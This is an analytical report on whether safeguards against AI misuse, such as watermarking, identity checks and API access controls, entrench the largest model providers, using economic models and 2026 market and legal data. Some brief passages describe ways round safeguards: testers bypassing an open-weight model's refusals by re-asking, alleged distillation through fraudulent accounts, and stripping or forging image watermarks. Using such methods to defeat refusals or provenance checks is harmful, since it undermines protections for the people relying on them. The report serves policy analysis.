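# Do safeguards against AI misuse entrench the largest model providers?

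## The safeguards in question and what entrenchment means

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the governments that regulate them, use several kinds of safeguard against the misuse of AI models. Some label what a model produces. Others control who may use a model or rent the computers that run one. Critics say these measures also protect the largest model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from competition. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could entrench the biggest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

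Provenance requirements oblige the maker of an AI system to include evidence of origin in its output. The evidence may be a watermark (a statistical pattern hidden in the pixels or words) or signed metadata (a tamper-evident record attached to the file). For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect.

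API access controls apply at the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and gets answers. They include terms of use, identity checks, volume limits and bans. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. One practice providers want to stop is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the accusation remains contested.

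Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where a bank must verify a client's identity before opening an account. A KYC rule for compute puts the same duty on cloud companies that rent out processing power. The US Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

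An approved list, or allowlist, reverses the usual default by withholding an ability from everyone except people the provider has vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity freer use of its models for work such as finding software flaws. Such requests look much the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker, so the provider checks the person instead.

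### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these measures require a company to stand between the user and the model, and whether one does depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners. Every request arrives under an account, so the provider can scan or refuse the request, ban the account or retire the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. When someone runs it on a private machine, the developer receives no requests to inspect and has no account to ban.

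The remaining protection is in the weights themselves, mostly training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such training is often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. Developers also cannot recall weights that others have copied.

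Identity checks on compute are a partial exception. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so almost anybody who wants to run it must rent hardware from a company that could ask for identification. The reach of these checks probably shrinks with time. The research organisation Epoch AI, which lists its findings on its page *Open-weight models*, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the most capable models of the day within a year or less.

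Safeguards that work only at an API are an awkward starting point for the entrenchment claim, because they burden closed providers, including the largest, and leave open-weight developers alone. The White House's voluntary framework is somewhat like this, since it reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The claim is stronger when a government tries to extend such safeguards to open-weight developers. If it required them to monitor use and ban users, they could not comply once the weights were out, so the rule would amount to a ban on releasing open weights.

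### What counts as entrenchment

Entrenchment means a lasting advantage that a safeguard gives the largest providers, beyond what they already get from scale, capital and better products. A safeguard entrenches a large provider if it makes the provider's lead over its rivals larger than it would otherwise be, all else equal, and the lead remains larger after firms have had time to adjust. The lead could be measured by share of sales or the cost of serving a customer, for example. A large lead alone doesn't show entrenchment, because it could come from the provider's other advantages. Nobody can observe the same market with and without the safeguard at the same time, so the evidence has to come from places where a safeguard took effect on a known date or affected only some firms.

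Concentration caused by scale alone is the easiest thing to mistake for entrenchment by safeguards. Training a model costs a great deal once, while serving one more user costs little, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) explains in *AI and the Economy*, so a firm with many customers spreads the training cost thinly. Taboga adds that customers also buy the tools around the model, reliable service, and a supplier they can hold liable. Switching providers also means rebuilding whatever they have connected to the model. A provider with these advantages would lead even without watermarks or identity checks.

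Regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern, is a possible cause of entrenchment, and critics tend to conflate the two. Either can occur without the other. An official with no ties to industry can write an honest rule whose paperwork only a large firm can afford, and a lobby can win the rule it wanted and still see a newcomer overtake its members. A rule's effect on competition also doesn't depend on its proposer's motive. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a ban on American businesses' use of open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal. One can doubt his account of his goal and still accept that the ban would protect those companies, whoever proposed it. The largest companies also disagree about restricting open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google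 and OpenAI all signed a letter that month urging Washington not to do so, while Anthropic did not sign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

A cost that falls on every provider in proportion to its size is not evidence of entrenchment. If a watermarking rule added one per cent to every provider's cost of generating an image, prices would rise a little and customers would be worse off, which is a reason to dislike the rule, but the firms' ranking would stay the same. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller firms. A $2 million audit is negligible for a company that takes in billions each quarter, but it is 40 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in $5 million a year.

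### Who could lose

"Small players" covers at least three groups that have quite different interests and could lose from a safeguard. The first is rival frontier developers, which have the money to train top models but trail the leaders in sales. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, is one example. The second is small and open-weight developers, from university groups to Moonshot. The third is small firms that train no models and buy access to them for their own products or staff.

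A safeguard can hurt one of these groups and spare or even help another. Amodei supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. That would burden SpaceXAI and Moonshot but not a university group. Controls against distillation burden developers who want to copy a stronger model, but affect an ordinary software firm only if a check blocks its account by mistake. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would take a cheaper option away from customers such as Lindy, a start-up mentioned by Taboga that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

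Restricting one competitor need not benefit the market leaders. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Kimi K3 came out, shares in two other Chinese laboratories with open-weight models, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Futures that tracked the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets on those days, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the release. Still, they suggest that a rule restricting only Kimi K3 would have helped Zhipu and MiniMax more than Anthropic and OpenAI.

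### The market in late 2026

How concentrated the market looks depends heavily on the measure. By spending, it is very concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share rose from 88% to 95% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%, so companies' positions can change quickly even as the market becomes more concentrated.

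The market looks somewhat less concentrated when measured by customers. Ramp, a corporate spending company, tracks which AI firms its business clients pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share rose 2.2 percentage points in a month. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, notes that these data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. The data also show small businesses adopting AI more slowly than larger ones. The revenue behind these figures is highly concentrated, with 1% of businesses supplying 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

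The closed models are losing share by volume. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, and it measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) handled 64% of its tokens in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026, although their traffic grew nearly fortyfold. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, suggests this is because customers send high-value tasks to closed models and bulk work to cheap open ones. Menlo's figures fit this explanation, with open models at 19% of usage and 4% of spending. So does an older estimate, cited by Brookings in *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Their share of usage is now much lower on OpenRouter,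 where switching is easy, but the revenue estimate seems to have held.

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in capability by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a short lag, because models now improve a lot in a few months. Short delays matter for the same reason. A safeguard that held up every open release by two months would lengthen a four-month lag by half.

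The leading providers now need more capital than any start-up could raise. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion, and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to the share prospectus it updated on 2 November (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A later filing raised the commitments to $900.9 billion, of which Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Spread evenly, that is more than $100 billion a year, and Anthropic's sales were then running at about $81 billion a year.

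### The baseline problem

Since entrenchment is the difference between two leads, it is hard for a safeguard to add much where L₀ is already enormous. A safeguard that cost a would-be frontier developer $50 million would be tiny next to commitments in the hundreds of billions, and a firm that cannot raise the larger sum will never get as far as paying the smaller one. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that compute needs effectively exclude most organisations from building competitive general models. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which has a commercial interest in alternatives to the big models, but the filings support their claim. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also treats the race between open and closed models as largely a matter of economic staying power, and forecasts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will run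 into funding trouble first.

This seems right for a newcomer starting from nothing, but less so for the few firms close behind the leaders. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, and a month later its Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of capability tests. Capital did constrain Moonshot afterwards, when it had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve the demand, but by then it had already reached that rank. If distillation helped, as Anthropic alleges and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied, then an effective control on distillation could have kept out a competitor that the cost of compute had not. Such controls may not work well, however, since Amodei concedes that a provider can often identify the accounts only after much of the copying has happened (The Next Web, 2026).

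The same safeguard is a heavier burden for providers that charge less and have smaller customers. GLM-5.2 sold for $1.40 per million input tokens when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10, which leaves GLM-5.2's sellers less room to absorb a fixed cost. The median firm in Kharazian's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. At that rate a ten-person company spends about $163 a month, so a provider has little reason to pay somebody to vet it by hand.

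## Four ways a safeguard can favour large providers

A safeguard can favour large providers by adding a cost that does not grow with a firm's sales, by raising small rivals' costs more than the leader's, by making newcomers earn trust slowly, or by leaving the decision to a gatekeeper with its own interests. All four can happen without anyone intending to harm small firms, although a firm that did intend harm could exploit them.

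### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose a rule requires every provider to buy the same annual audit, however many customers it has. The audit lowers the number of firms the market can support, and a textbook model shows by how much. In the model, buyers pay a price P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how fast the price falls as the quantity grows. The firms are identical. Each spends c per unit and a fixed sum F to be in the market, and chooses its output taking the others' output as given.

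With n firms in the market, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a price that exceeds c by (a − c)/(n + 1). Its profit is the product of the two, less F. New firms enter for as long as they can make a profit, so entry stops when profit reaches zero, which happens at

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

Mankiw and Whinston's *Free entry and social inefficiency* (1986) uses the same market as its first example. If (a − c)²/b is 100 and F is 1, the formula gives nine firms. If the audit raises F to 4, it gives four firms. Each of the four sells twice as much as before, and the margin between price and c doubles.

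The four survivors are bigger, but they earn no more, because entry drives profit to zero in both cases. The rule can favour a particular firm only if that firm pays less than the others. Suppose one of the four already ran the same checks, so its fixed cost stays at 1. Like the rest, it earns 4 before fixed costs, so its profit rises from 0 to 3. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition, describes the same two effects. Compliance costs cut every firm's profit, but the weakest firms then close and leave their customers to the others. For large, profitable firms, the second effect can outweigh the first.

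The effect depends on how the new cost compares with the fixed costs that firms already pay. If it costs $100 million to enter a market, a $2 million audit lowers n + 1 by about 1%. If it costs $500,000, the same audit lowers n + 1 by 55%. So an audit rule could empty a market for small specialised models while hardly changing the number of frontier developers. Similarly, in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a fixed cost common to open and proprietary models does not affect the choice between them unless it is large enough to change who takes part.

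A size threshold removes the effect for the firms it exempts. Their F stays at 1, and the market still has room for nine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way of deciding which firms must comply. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning on regulatory documents from 1970 to 2018 to estimate compliance costs, and found that when they rise, small firms lose sales and profitability while large firms gain both. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, the economists Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found that medium-sized firms in the United States bore the heaviest costs, 47% more than small firms and 18% more than large ones. Exemptions may explain this, since a medium-sized firm may be too big to qualify for them and too small to spread the cost. In AI, that description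 seems to fit a developer close behind the leaders better than a university group.

Having fewer firms isn't necessarily worse for society. Mankiw and Whinston show that free entry tends to attract too many sellers of the same product, because part of what a newcomer earns is business taken from others, while its fixed cost is an added cost to society. In their linear market, seven firms enter when three would be best. They conclude that an entry tax, such as a licence fee, could make society better off. An audit differs from a tax because it uses up people's time instead of transferring money to the state. In the example with nine firms, the value that buyers get, less all costs, is 40.5. A licence fee of 3 would leave four firms and raise that figure to 44. An audit that costs 3 would also leave four firms but lower the figure to 32, so it would need to improve safety by an amount worth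 at least 8.5. Where buyers value variety, as they probably do among AI models, Mankiw and Whinston find that free entry can attract too few firms, which makes losing some of them more harmful.

### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market in which one large firm sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. If a rule makes each unit more expensive for the small firms to supply, they offer less at any given price, some of their customers turn to the large firm, and it can charge more. The large firm gains if, at its old level of output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost, and it can gain more by adjusting its output.

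Their condition also gives the fraction of the fringe's extra cost that ends up in the price:

1 / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)).

Here σ is the dominant firm's share of sales, and ε and εₛ are the percentages by which demand falls and the fringe's supply grows when the price rises by 1%. If, for illustration, σ is 60%, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2, the fraction is about 0.62. An identity-checking rule that adds $1.00 to the fringe's cost per million tokens can then raise the price by 62 cents. A large provider that spreads its checking software over far more traffic might pay only 20 cents, so it would earn 42 cents more per million tokens.

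Raising rivals' costs would appeal to a firm that wanted to hurt them. Predatory pricing, the better-known tactic, means selling at a loss now in the hope of profits after the rivals have gone. Raising their costs doesn't require a loss, and it is profitable even if every rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman observe that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it. They also cite Oliver Williamson's account of an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for dominant, capital-intensive ones.

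The gain vanishes if customers can easily do without the product. If ε is 3 instead of 0.5, the price can rise by only 21 cents, and the provider that pays 20 cents barely breaks even. The gain also shrinks when the fringe is already tiny, because few sales are left to shift to the leader. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were a single firm with the 95% share of business API spending that Menlo Ventures estimates, and the other numbers stayed the same, the price could rise by 17 cents. With closed models' 23% share of tokens on OpenRouter instead, it could rise by 75 cents. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether cheap open-weight models belong to the same market.

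The effect can reverse when a safeguard, such as an identity check at an API, burdens only closed providers. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market in which the established company faces more pressure over safety than newcomers do. A newcomer can commit more safety violations before its reputation suffers, so it can concentrate on performance and needs less data to compete. Scrutiny that falls mainly on the leader thus makes entry easier, but it also leads to a race to the bottom on safety.

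A purely fixed cost doesn't fit Salop and Scheffman's formula because it doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit. It can still drive some small firms out, with much the same result for the leader. Hviid and Olczak extend the theory to fixed costs in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, noting that earlier work dealt mainly with costs that vary with output.

### Filtering by reputation

Many safeguards judge a sender or an account by its record, so they have to start with a guess about anyone who has none. Statisticians often write this guess as a Beta distribution. Beta(2,8) treats a newcomer as if it had already sent two good messages and eight bad ones, so the expected chance that its next message is legitimate is 2 in 10. Each clean message adds one to the good count, so after k of them the estimate is (2 + k)/(10 + k). A filter that accepts senders at 90% would accept this one after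 70 clean messages, because 72/80 is 90%.

With these illustrative numbers, a company that sends thousands of messages a day collects 70 clean ones within an hour, while a small firm that sends five a week needs fourteen weeks. Each time a recipient wrongly marks one of the small firm's messages as spam, the firm needs nine more clean ones to make up for it.

Fourteen weeks is the optimistic case because it assumes that the filter's operator finds out whether each blocked message was legitimate. If staff check one blocked message in ten, the wait becomes 140 weeks. If the system deletes blocked messages unread, the count never rises and the firm waits indefinitely, however well it behaves.

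*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) describes the same trap in a model of hiring. Unprejudiced employers each hire one worker in turn and share what they learn, but they can discover a worker's skill only by hiring that worker. If early bad luck makes a minority group look less able than it is, employers rarely hire from it and so never collect the evidence that would correct them. The average loss per hire fades over time when the groups are the same size, but the expected loss per hire doesn't fade when one group is smaller. A subsidy for hiring from the underrated group can fix this. It can end once employers have enough data, and its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires. The equivalent for a filter would be to let a sample of unknown senders through until the operator has learned how they behave.

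There is a good reason to restrict newcomers at first. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models strangers who meet in random pairs, each of whom gains by cheating the other. Cooperation can last if everyone keeps the same name, because people can punish known cheats. But if people can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a stranger. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment for a while. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges would be a large-scale example of this use of new names.

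One remedy they consider is an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers but excludes people who have little to gain from joining. The alternative is an identifier that each person can obtain only once, issued with encryption so that it doesn't reveal who the person is. A passport check is a cruder version of this identifier, without the anonymity. If passing the check let a newcomer start at Beta(8,2), they would need ten clean messages instead of 70. The check could therefore add a fixed cost for a small firm and still shorten its wait.

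Human reviewers can similarly favour large providers. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a drug regulator that learns about a product's dangers gradually and cannot easily withdraw an approval. The regulator keeps reviewing until approving the product is worth more than gathering further evidence. It has less to learn about a firm that applies often, so it approves that firm's products sooner, sometimes even when the firm's safety reputation is below the industry average. *Certified Safe* (2024), which examines approval rules for frontier AI, likewise predicts that firms with many products will face shorter reviews and need less evidence.

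Help from the gatekeeper can offset this. Under its breakthrough therapy programme, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some promising drugs close guidance during development. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) reports that the programme shortened the last stage before application more for inexperienced firms than for experienced ones. A small sender can also rely on a large company's record by sending through that company. Its messages then get delivered, but it becomes the large company's customer.

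### Discretion

Some safeguards require a person to decide each case, and reviewers have limited time. Two reviewers who together work 80 hours a week and spend four hours on each application can decide 20 a week. Suppose 10 large firms and 60 small ones apply each week. If the reviewers take the biggest accounts first, every large firm gets an answer within the week, while the small firms share the other ten places and their queue grows by 50 a week. After ten weeks, 500 small firms would be waiting, and clearing that queue at ten a week would take nearly a year.

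A company has good reason to order the queue this way. If a reviewer's time costs $75 an hour, the company would spend $300 to vet the ten-person firm that pays $163 a month. Hiring enough reviewers would solve the problem, and in this example seven would be enough. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff.

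Reviewers may also read some applications less closely than others. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Discrimination*, tracked how much effort employers and landlords in two countries put into reading applications. Employers looked less closely at résumés with minority names, while landlords sought more information about applicants with such names. The researchers' explanation is that a selective employer rejects most people, so a closer look can only help a candidate, whereas a landlord accepts most and looks closely to find reasons to refuse. By the same logic, unfamiliar small applicants could lose out both when a provider runs an approved list, because it would neglect them, and when it looks for accounts to ban, because it would examine them most closely.

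The conflict of interest is sharper when the provider competes with the firms it judges. Suppose a software company buys $1 million of model access a year and uses it to sell a coding tool worth $6 million a year. The model's provider also sells a coding tool, and it keeps 40 cents of every dollar from API sales and 50 cents of every dollar from its tool. If it bans the company over a doubtful security flag and a third of the company's customers switch to the provider's tool, it loses $400,000 and gains $1 million. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models this kind of exclusion formally for AI. The incentive disappears if the company can move to an equally good model from another provider, because it then keeps its customers and the first provider only loses $400,000. A provider therefore has the most to gain from judging a competitor harshly when no other model is good enough for the job.

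Gatekeepers have favoured themselves in other markets. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that it had been pushing rival shopping-comparison services down its search results since 2008 while displaying its own prominently. An EU court upheld the decision in 2021. Kittaka, Sato and Zennyo (2023), in *Self-Preferencing by Platforms*, reviewed the research on such cases and found that the effect on consumers depends heavily on the form of favouritism and the market, though there were few empirical tests. Decarolis and Li (2026), in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, add that a remedy aimed at only one side of a platform, buyers or sellers, can leave people worse off overall.

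### Telling the mechanisms apart

When large firms get through while small ones wait, the cause could be reputation, a queue ordered by size, favouritism or political influence. Carpenter warns that evidence people take for regulatory capture often fits a neutral regulator equally well. Enough data can sometimes separate the explanations. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) analysed 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, with measures of each firm's past applications and lobbying budget. The FDA's familiarity with the firm accounted for 30% to 55% of large firms' advantage in approval time. Together with the agency's habit of hurrying the first drugs for a disease, it accounted for as much as 70%. Lobbying and other signs of political influence had no consistent effect. The advantage may not be permanent, since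 the paper mentions an earlier study that found it had disappeared in recent years.

For AI safeguards, the useful comparisons are these:

| Mechanism | What would show it at work | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | After a rule starts, small firms that it covers leave or stop entering, while exempt ones carry on | Rising training costs in the same period |
| Raising rivals' costs | Prices rise, small rivals sell less, and the leader's margin grows although its own costs rose | Stronger demand for the leader's product |
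| Reputation | Well-behaved newcomers fail often, and acceptance rises with the length of a sender's record, whatever its owner's size | Newcomers who really are riskier |
| Queue ordered by size | Among applicants with equally long records, bigger spenders get answers sooner | Better paperwork from large firms |
| Conflict of interest | Refusals of competing firms jump when the gatekeeper launches a rival product | A real outbreak of abuse among those firms |

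Outsiders can observe prices and the number of firms, but most of the data needed for the last three rows is available only to the gatekeeper. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but seven reported no measure of use or outcomes.

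## Provenance requirements for AI-generated content

Provenance rules mainly add fixed costs, because a company has to build marking into its product and maintain it however many customers it has. The cost depends on whether the company uses a watermark or signed metadata.

### Watermarks

An image watermark is a set of pixel changes too small for people to notice but readable by a matching detector. For example, a developer might choose a string of 48 bits and, after the model generates a picture, use a small program to adjust the pixels until the detector reads those bits. From an unmarked picture, the detector reads effectively 48 random bits, and the chance that 41 or more match the developer's string is about one in 3 million. The detector can therefore tolerate seven wrong bits, from cropping or compression for instance, and still almost never flag an unmarked picture.

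Developers can also mark a picture while the model is making it. A diffusion model, the common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The developer puts a known pattern in the starting noise, and the detector works backwards from the finished picture to look for it. This takes more computing power, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025).

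Adding a watermark after generation costs little. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open-weight image models, use a free open-source library that writes and reads the marks. Detection is harder to organise, because each method needs its own detector and some developers keep theirs private, as Meta did when Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote. Screenshots, compression and ordinary photo editors can strip watermarks, according to *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anyone can also forge a watermark by passing a genuine photo through a generator that returns it unchanged except for the mark.

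### Signed metadata and the trust list

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When a tool that follows the standard saves an image, it writes a manifest, a short record of which tool made the file and what edits it applied. The tool adds a hash of the image, a number that changes if the image data changes, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the toolmaker holds. Viewing software checks the signature with the matching public key, which is in a certificate included with the file, and recomputes the hash to see whether the image has changed.

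The provenance record is easy to remove, and social media sites often delete metadata when users upload a picture. C2PA therefore lets toolmakers add a watermark that software can use to find a stored copy of the record, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains.

A certificate identifies the tool or device that signed the file. A photographer or publisher who wants a verified name in the record needs a separate identity credential, according to *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, a product page from the certificate seller SSL.com. Neither credential shows that the picture is truthful.

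Anyone can create a key and a certificate, so viewing software uses C2PA's trust list to decide which signatures to trust. The list names the authorities allowed to issue certificates, and they may issue them only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. Under the looser rules that applied until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026.

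To join the programme, a toolmaker signs a legal agreement and documents how its product generates and stores keys and resists abuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Staff then ask follow-up questions. The description doesn't list a fee, so the main cost is probably engineers' and lawyers' time. C2PA also publishes free code for signing files, but the certificate seller DigiCert (2026) warns that a trusted signing service requires much more than adding a library. The programme adds a fixed cost of the kind that reduces the number of small firms.

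Some sellers have lowered the costs that follow conformance. SSL.com gives conforming products a basic certificate free for one year, with 10,000 timestamps. Without a timestamp, a signature stops being valid when the certificate expires, and a tool that timestamps 200 images a day would use up the free allowance in 50 days. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, SSL.com's chief executive, Grove, concedes that extra rigour costs money and that large organisations can absorb the cost more easily.

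C2PA decides which products conform to its standard, and some of its members sell image generators and editing software that compete with the products under review. This is a conflict of interest, but C2PA publishes its criteria, which concern security, so applicants could fairly easily challenge a refusal in public.

### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally covered only companies whose generators had more than 1,000,000 monthly users. They had to hide a machine-readable disclosure in every image, video or audio clip, offer a free detector for their own output and give users the option of a visible label. Eight weeks later the governor signed SB 1000, which deleted the user threshold with immediate effect. The main duties are now these:

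| Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| California: makers of image, video or audio generators | Hide a disclosure in the output and offer a free tool that reads it | 2 August 2026 above 1,000,000 monthly users; 30 September 2026 for the rest |
| California: sites that offer models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that leaves the disclosure out | 1 January 2027 |
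| California: platforms with over 2,000,000 monthly users | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras and phones | Embed a record of origin by default | Devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |
| EU: providers of generative AI systems | Mark text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin | 2 August 2026 |
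| EU: organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) imposes the duties on sites, platforms and camera makers. The text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires the hidden disclosure to include the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be extremely hard to remove and must work with widely recognised industry standards.

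The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider fails to comply counts as a separate violation. A year of non-compliance would therefore cost a provider of any size at least $1.8 million.

SB 1000 also lowered some costs. Providers may now send users to someone else's verification tool and no longer have to offer the visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small company can probably link to a free checker instead of maintaining its own.

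Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers similar ground, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Its marking duty applies as far as is technically feasible, and regulators must take the cost into account. Open-source systems are not exempt. The European Commission published a code of practice with practical steps for complying on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that it will become a reference point for showing compliance. A company that uses its own method will presumably have to explain it to regulators, which is easier with a legal department. The academics who chaired the code's working group on marking say that the European and Californian rules are aligned, so one implementation may serve for both.

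Article 50 and California's law differ in who carries the burden. Article 50 applies to finished systems such as apps and websites, so a laboratory that only publishes a model's weights has no marking duty under it. The duty falls on whoever builds an app around the weights, which may be a much smaller firm. California's law seems to reach the publisher of the weights as well, and its definition of a hosting site mentions model weights.

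### Who was already marking images

Large companies were well ahead of small ones on provenance before either law applied. In early 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators by asking each for an innocuous picture ("A PhD student") and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the resulting files for metadata, watermarks and C2PA records, and read each company's documentation and any public code.

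Only 19 of the 50 systems marked their images in a way that software could read, and five of those marked only some images. The 19 included 8 of the 10 systems from companies that ran their own model in their own app, 6 of the 15 apps that bought access to a model through an API, 2 of the 10 tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 3 of the 15 apps that put their own brand on an undisclosed model. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to delete, and eight used an invisible watermark.

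These figures describe the starting position, so they can't show the rules' effects since then. They suggest that the new duties cost the leading companies less, because most had already paid for marking. But cost may not be the only reason for the gap. Many of the companies that marked images also run a search engine or social network, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that these companies wanted to keep AI images out of their feeds and training data. The maker of a small picture app has no such motive, and some of its customers would rather have images without a mark.

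Developers that marked images in their own products often didn't mark them for customers using the same model through an API, or those customers didn't keep the marks. This left the smallest companies to add their own.

### Open-weight image models

If a ten-person laboratory in California publishes an image model for anyone to download, the easiest way to mark the pictures is to add a watermarking step to the sample code, but users can delete that step in a minute. Many of the audited systems that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs produced pictures without the watermark that those developers' code can add.

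Signed metadata doesn't help much either. Signing requires a private key, and if the laboratory included its key in the model download, anyone could extract it and sign anything in the laboratory's name. Only a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the key secret.

The remaining option is to build the watermark into the model's weights. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) retrained the decoder, the last stage of an image model, so that every picture it produces contains a fixed 48-bit message, which leaves no separate watermarking step to delete. Their detector still recognised more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, with a false alarm rate below one in a million.

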